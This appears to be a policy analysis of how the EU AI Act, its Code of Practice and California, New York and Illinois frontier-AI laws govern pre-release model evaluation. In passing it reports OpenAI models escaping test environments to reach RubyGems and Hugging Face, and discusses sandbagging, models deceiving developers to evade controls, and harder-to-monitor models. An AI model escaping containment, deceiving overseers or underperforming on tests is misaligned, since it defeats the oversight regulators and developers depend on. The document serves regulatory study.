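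The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties begin when large-scale pre-training begins and end only when the developer retires the model. Parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, which suggests that unreleased models matter under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exemption for purely internal processes in recital 97 does not extend to models with systemic risk. However, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot override an article.

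Whether the research exclusion applies probably depends on what the staff are doing. It fits well if they are testing the model in a closed environment. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

If staff use the model to write code for the company's products, it is harder to call this research or prototyping. The developer could still argue that the model is not on the EU market. But the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union", so this defence may depend on whether the engineers work in San Francisco or Dublin.

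A developer that releases a model to only a few partners in the EU still places it on the market. Supplying one business customer there is enough, even if the developer charges nothing.

The Commission could also point to the guidelines, which count everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the version under test shares its pre-training with a model already on sale in the EU, the developer can't easily claim that the tested version has not yet reached the market.

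A middle reading seems the most defensible. The Commission would struggle to enforce Article 55 against a wholly new model that has never left the developer's test environment, but once the model is released, it can ask what the developer has done about risks since training began. This reading would still leave a gap for a model that a company keeps for itself indefinitely, however capable it is. The guidelines don't settle the matter, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

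### From an information request to a fine

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may talk to the developer informally first.

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model, either to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes the access the Commission can demand, which includes the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also have the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because a developer could otherwise learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

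The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous twelve months. This could rule out some of the most experienced people, because many specialist evaluators work for the developers they test.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would achieve little if the developer had already published the weights.

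Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing an information request is enough alone for a fine. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

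Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the conduct to decide. If it sees an urgent risk of serious harm, it can act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to prior approval, but the developer is free to release the model unless the Commission intervenes.

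### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

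Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It did not send the questions to every developer of an advanced model, because it had already been in close contact with some.

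According to Euractiv, the Commission's requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and its safety questions were a separate set. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* is less detailed and lists model security, transparency and copyright as the subjects of requests to about 30 companies. Such reports can give the wrong impression of how much the Commission was checking safety. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

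In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that requests had gone out but did not name the companies. She had told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

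The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern testing inside the companies, so the Commission is acting on its broad reading of the Act before any court has approved it.

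By early December the Commission had announced no evaluations under Article 92, no restrictions on any model and no fines. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to go further.

Staffing may be a more lasting limit. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 people. A month earlier, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A team of either size would be large enough to read documents from the leading developers and perhaps examine a few models closely, but too small to repeat each developer's tests before every major release.

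### Who checks what developers declare

The AI Office usually knows only what a developer tells it. The developer estimates its own training compute, which largely determines whether Article 55 applies. The developer then chooses and runs the tests, judges the remaining risk and reports its own incidents.

Incident reporting under the Act has already failed at least once. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report on a May 2026 incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. Even so, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

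In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other organisations made verification one of their main demands. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was among those who joined them. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

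The Act contains some checks. A developer that supplies false information risks the same maximum fine as one that skips its evaluation. A non-EU developer's representative must verify that the developer has met its duties, and must resign and inform the AI Office if it believes the developer is breaking them. But the developer chooses the representative, who may lack the expertise to judge an evaluation of biological weapons risk. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. They could be more useful than the representative, because an employee may know about a test that the developer left out of its documentation.

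A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. This is mostly right legally, at least for released models. With access to a model's weights, the AI Office could rerun a developer's evaluation and compare the results. Benifei agrees that the powers exist, but he told Soares that the Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

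Extra staff would not remove every limit on verification. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in the same article that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. The AI Office would then have to investigate a model that no longer runs, using whatever records the developer kept. The Office could not tell from the weights alone how much compute went into training or whether the developer discarded an unfavourable test. It would need the company's internal logs or a witness.

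## The EU Code of Practice as proof of compliance

The EU's Code of Practice supplies the practical detail that Article 55 leaves out, such as how long testing should take. Developers that sign and follow the code can use their adherence as evidence that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them.

EU product law has long worked in a similar way. If a toy maker follows the official technical standard for toys, the law presumes that its toys meet the safety rules, but the maker may prove their safety in another way. The code offers developers less protection. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the European Commission could still find that a signatory that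 followed the code had broken the Act.

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluation, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

### Article 56 and the drafting of the code

Article 56 of the Act instructs the AI Office to encourage and assist the drafting of codes on the duties in Articles 53 and 55. European standards bodies would normally work out the details of such duties, but this can take years, as interface, a Berlin think tank, points out, and the duties were due to apply from August 2025. Developers can rely on the code until a formal European standard replaces it.

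Drafting of the Code began in July 2024. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the work through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, was one of three chairs responsible for the safety chapter.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began, according to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice*. By then the Commission was trying to cut red tape for businesses, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) saw as a difficult context for a code meant to explain new rules. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission, and the final text has ten. The lower number does not prove that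 the drafters weakened the code, because they could have merged some commitments.

### What a signature changes

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. When supervising signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. It may also reduce a fine because of their commitments, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes.

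A developer that doesn't sign the code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the code's. It also warns that such developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

Signing the code doesn't limit the Commission's powers, but the Commission can fine developers only for breaching the Act, not for breaking the code itself. In the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith, but this leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each new version. A developer that refused a stricter version would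 presumably have to prove compliance in another way.

OpenAI signed the code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. Yet the company filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI could use that as a defence, but the case shows that signing the code doesn't guarantee even basic reporting.

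### The safety framework and risk scenarios

A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a safety framework. It defines "systemic risk tiers" (levels of dangerous capability) and describes the safeguards the developer will need at each. It also lists the points during training when the developer will run quick tests, and estimates when the developer's models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. METR has published a free template for the framework.

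The framework must also specify who is responsible for managing risk. One recommendation is that the executive who monitors risk not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for this part of the code.

Next, the developer identifies the systemic risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, starting from five broad types, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and harm to animals ("non-human welfare"). The developer may conclude that none of these additional risks is systemic for its model.

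For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber scenario, a criminal gang might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and shut down several hospitals at once. The code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. These choices have a large effect on the tests. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios, so a developer that describes only amateur attackers can run weaker tests.

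### Requirements for evaluations

Before testing, the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, expert interviews and studies of competing models. It uses this information to design the evaluations, which must be "at least state-of-the-art". They can include question sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, to give testers a chance of finding unexpected behaviour.

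Evaluations must measure what they claim to measure, predict behaviour outside the test, and give similar results when repeated. Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities, a process the code calls elicitation. They may do this by training the model further, improving their prompts, giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. They should also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could because it has detected a test.

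The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared this requirement with the published practice of eight AI companies. It found some reports of suitable methods, such as giving a model five attempts at a task and counting the task as passed if any attempt succeeds. This is a reasonable way to test for misuse, since a criminal can also try more than once.

The code sets out what a developer must give its evaluation teams:

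- **Access:** as appropriate, the model's internal activations, raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information:** the model's specifications, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), and relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time:** enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. A period of "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods.
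- **Resources:** enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

The teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate or three years of relevant work are among the suggested qualifications.

The code gives twenty business days, about four weeks, as an example, so a developer could justify a shorter period for a simple test it has run many times. The three-day test of a chatbot discussed earlier would be much harder to justify if the model posed systemic risk. When it reports to the AI Office, the developer also has to describe the access and resources it provided.

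In addition to its own tests, the developer must have qualified external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in that risk and good information security, and the developer must give them adequate access, time and resources. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, so it can't train the next model on their questions.

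An external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Read literally, this requirement could exclude a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI company. A developer that can't find anyone suitable may go ahead without external evaluators, but only if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

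### From test results to a decision

The developer uses the scenarios and test results to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. It can express the estimate in numbers or in words, such as the code's example "moderate". This flexibility is understandable, because nobody has good data on how often AI models will contribute to harms such as criminals shutting down hospitals. But the AI Office can't easily compare different developers' estimates as a result.

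The developer then compares the results with its tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For the cyber scenario, a developer might set one tier at finding known types of flaw and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and attackers may get around its safeguards.

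If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attack. Security must at least protect the model against a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer doesn't need this security for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

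Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. That promise should restrain even a signatory that keeps a dangerous model for its own staff, whether or not Article 55 applies to unreleased models.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a model report with a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, a developer that accepted the cyber risk because the model could not work without human help should state that better tools could remove that limitation. The report must also include the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. The samples let the AI Office check for itself such things as whether a model failed a task or refused to try it.

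The developer must send the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. It only has to publish a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| During training | Runs quick tests at the points named in its framework |
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Approves the framework, then sends it to the AI Office within five business days |
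| Before release | Completes the full risk assessment |
| By the day of release | Sends the model report |
| Every six months after release | Updates the report for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| At least every 12 months after release | Reviews the framework |

If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit its full model report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office may therefore not see the test results until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

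### A small update to a released model

A developer doesn't need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which the code calls the safe reference model. The reference model must have either gone through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or reached the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, so it can't normally use a competitor's closed model.

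The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no other known difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could make it materially more dangerous. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a model might need external testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

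Suppose a developer put a chatbot through the full assessment in January and has a new version ready in April, trained to write more clearly. The developer must update its model report and repeat the assessment before release only if the change materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Training the model to write more clearly probably doesn't, so the developer may not need the exception. If it does repeat the assessment, the exception should let it do so without external evaluators.

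The result is different if the April version can also run programs and browse the web. These tools could make it much more useful to an attacker, even if its scores on a simple cyber benchmark stay the same. The developer would have to reassess the cyber risk before release and could not rely on the benchmark to avoid external testing. It could perhaps still use the exception for manipulation, if it had good reason to think the tools did not affect that risk.

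A series of small updates is harder to judge. If the chatbot's score on a cyber benchmark rises from 40% in January to 43% in April and 46% in July, each step may look minor, and the developer might use the April version as the reference model for July. But if the April version skipped external testing, it arguably never completed the full assessment, since the code elsewhere describes such omissions as "exempted" parts of that process. On this reading, the developer should compare the July version with the January one. The drafters could have prevented the problem by stating this rule directly.

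A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if a serious incident shows that its risks were never acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. The code doesn't automatically require the developer to take the newer model off the market during that time.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories in August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter doesn't affect all of them. Its chairs said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected only about 5 to 15 developers in total to have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

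xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright rules as overreach and other parts of the code and the Act as harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

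Meta has its own safety framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) has compared with the code's measures. A gap analysis for the AI Office could work in much the same way. For example, where the code calls for external evaluators, Meta could show that it uses them or explain why its internal tests are just as reliable. Developers send these explanations to the AI Office, so outsiders can't easily tell how convincing they are.

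Refusing to sign may not reduce legal uncertainty much. Lawyers at William Fry argued that the code leaves non-signatories unsure of their position, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The code these companies rejected is still the most detailed description of adequate compliance. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way", which suggests that the code has become the standard for everyone.

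### Whether the code goes beyond the Act

The texts give Meta's objection some support. The code normally requires external evaluators, which the Act does not. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for an initial report. The Act also doesn't require a developer to stop if it finds a risk unacceptable.

The Commission replies that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps developers meet the ones they already have. This is legally correct, since a company can decline to sign, as Meta did. In practice the choice is less free, because a company that declines can expect more questions and has to explain how its approach differs from the code.

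Article 55 of the AI Act is so broad that any useful guidance has to add detail. Its duty to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods and reduce systemic risk can reasonably include external testing if internal teams tend to miss things. The Code's deadlines for incident reports are a sensible way to make "undue delay" precise. Its rule against going ahead with a model the developer considers unacceptably dangerous is close to what the duty to mitigate already implies, since a developer that releases such a model has not adequately mitigated the risk.

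External testing is the critics' strongest example. A non-signatory with a skilled and well-protected internal team could plausibly satisfy Article 55 without external testing. If the Commission fined that company only for having no external evaluators, the company would have a good case before the Court of Justice.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Other critics think the code demands too little, because each developer sets its own tiers and decides whether its model is safe enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms depend partly on the developers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena says nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would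 make them visible without telling developers what to choose.

The code's definitions add to this problem. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as best at the time. The "state of the art" must go further, but much of the relevant research takes place inside the same few companies, so the standard could fall if they all tested badly.

The code does limit the developer's freedom. The tiers must be measurable, the developer has to justify them before release, and the decision needs a safety margin. The model report must describe how the developer decided to go ahead and whether external evaluators influenced the decision. Martino Lena's claim about disclosure is therefore too strong for signatories, though it holds better for disclosure to the public, who may see only a summary.

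AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects these requirements to push companies towards measurably safer practice. That is plausible for companies whose frameworks used to define thresholds with little more than words like "severe". But a measurable tier can still be far too high. A developer that promised to stop only when its model could shut down a national power grid would satisfy the requirement for a measurable tier.

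The code requires the developer to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can reject a poor explanation and use its powers under the Act. To do this, the office needs staff who can judge technical arguments about cyberattacks or biological weapons. The chairs of the safety chapter supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff, more than twice the number reported in summer 2026.

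Setting one risk limit for all developers, as regulators do for some industrial hazards, would have been difficult for AI models in 2025 because nobody could reliably turn a test score into a probability of harm. A fixed limit on capability would be easier to check, but it could be wrong within months and would treat a well-protected model like one with no safeguards. Leaving the first decision about limits to developers was probably unavoidable, but the Commission could still publish examples of risk tiers it considers too high.

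## US state laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks

California, like the EU, lets developers make the first decision about what risk is acceptable. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, the rules by which they make that decision, and lets the state fine them for breaking it. Many of these companies had already promised in the Seoul commitments to write one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes frameworks as an established industry practice but finds that not all developers report enough to protect the public. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of California's text.

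### Who must publish what

SB 53 covers any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A model with one trillion parameters would exceed that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. As in the EU, later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

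Most of SB 53's duties fall on large developers. A start-up with billions in investment but few customers would not need a safety framework, however capable its model. It would still have to publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as intended uses and supported languages, but the law sets fines only for large developers.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics. Several of them concern the decision to release a model:

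- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer tests for them
- the safeguards it applies in response to the results
- how it reviews the results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards

Other topics include the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight.

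The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 limits to a few kinds of event, including some crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A single incident must also threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters each steal a small amount would fall outside the definition.

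The developer must follow its framework as well as publish it. It must also publish a model report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. Before publishing the report, the developer can let outsiders evaluate the model, because SB 53 doesn't count access for that purpose as release. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview probably would count as release, since its partners were using the model for their own defensive work.

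SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework. A company would break this rule if it announced that outside experts had tested a model for biological risks when nobody had. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. One maximum fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

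### What California leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not specify tests, passing scores or a minimum testing time, and it does not require outsiders to take part. A developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but it could apparently write that it uses none, as long as its model reports were accurate about this.

It is less clear whether a developer could skip testing altogether. METR argues that the Illinois law, which has almost the same wording, does require risk assessments, because a developer can't publish the results of assessments it never made. This seems right for California too, but the developer's framework still determines how demanding the assessments are. A developer that tests a chatbot for three days would comply if its framework promised three days and it reported them accurately, but it could face a penalty of up to $1 million if the framework promised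 a month.

SB 53 gives no official the power to approve, delay or recall a model. The nearest substitute is any commitment in a developer's own framework not to release a model above a certain threshold. Releasing one anyway is a violation, but the stated penalty is a fine, and the model can stay on the market.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring safety tests for some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have required companies to take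 extra measures against loss of control and could have led to mandatory audits.

SB 53's incident reporting rule has another gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, and KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

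KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. This reading is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, while the exclusion concerns tests of whether a model deceives its developer. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had risen.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it might be too late for lawmakers to act.

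For now, California learns about unreleased models mainly from summaries of the risks of using them internally, which large developers normally submit every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Employees who work on these risks can also report violations to the Attorney General, and SB 53 forbids their employers to retaliate. These employees may be the only people able to notice that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework.

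### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

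On evaluation, New York's law differs from California's mainly by a small change in wording. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while one in California need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's law doesn't define "in detail", but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and can consider further reporting requirements. The state could therefore tighten the duty without another statute. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's main definitions, such as which models count as frontier models.

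Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it adopted its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), every large developer must hire an auditor each year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

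The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full material.

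METR describes the audit as one of procedure, because the law doesn't tell the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran its cyber tests and compared the results with its threshold, but would have no duty to object if the threshold was far too high. The audit would still fill a gap, because SB 53 gives outsiders no routine way to check that the tests described in a system card took place.

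| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | Same wording as California |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
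| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Lawyers describe the combined effect of these laws differently. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description is more accurate for testing before release, because a developer could probably satisfy all three states with one framework detailed enough for New York, one report per model and a yearly audit for Illinois. The differences between the laws will matter more to the staff who report incidents.

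### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The group said that a model at this level needed special safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

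The two sides disagree about when the framework requires these safeguards. The Midas Project says a high cybersecurity rating is enough to trigger them. OpenAI said in the system card it published with the model that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Calvin, who had read the documents, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

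Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its position also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex having lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on its own experts' judgement and on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy. It has said that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to want more evidence than proxy tests and an internal opinion. It doesn't prove that the new model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards, since the best model on a benchmark may still fall short of OpenAI's threshold.

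If OpenAI misread its framework reasonably and in good faith, SB 53 would give it a defence against a charge of making a misleading statement about its compliance, but not against a charge of failing to comply with the framework. A court that agreed with the Midas Project could therefore fine OpenAI for an honest mistake, though perhaps not heavily. The court would first have to decide what an unclear framework required. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they also tend to apply penalties narrowly, so it is hard to predict how they would read a safety framework.

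The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. SB 53 only partly supports this argument. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and SB 53 sets no waiting period between the change and a release. A developer whose new model does not meet its framework could apparently rewrite the framework, release the model the same day and publish the justification a month later. It would still have to publish an accurate model report on the day of release.

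The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no finding or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

### Whether the laws reward vague frameworks

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 asks a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. This design gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of attacks by outside testers before every release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both release a model after one week of such attacks, only the first has clearly broken the law. Its lawyers would probably advise it to copy the second developer's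 wording.

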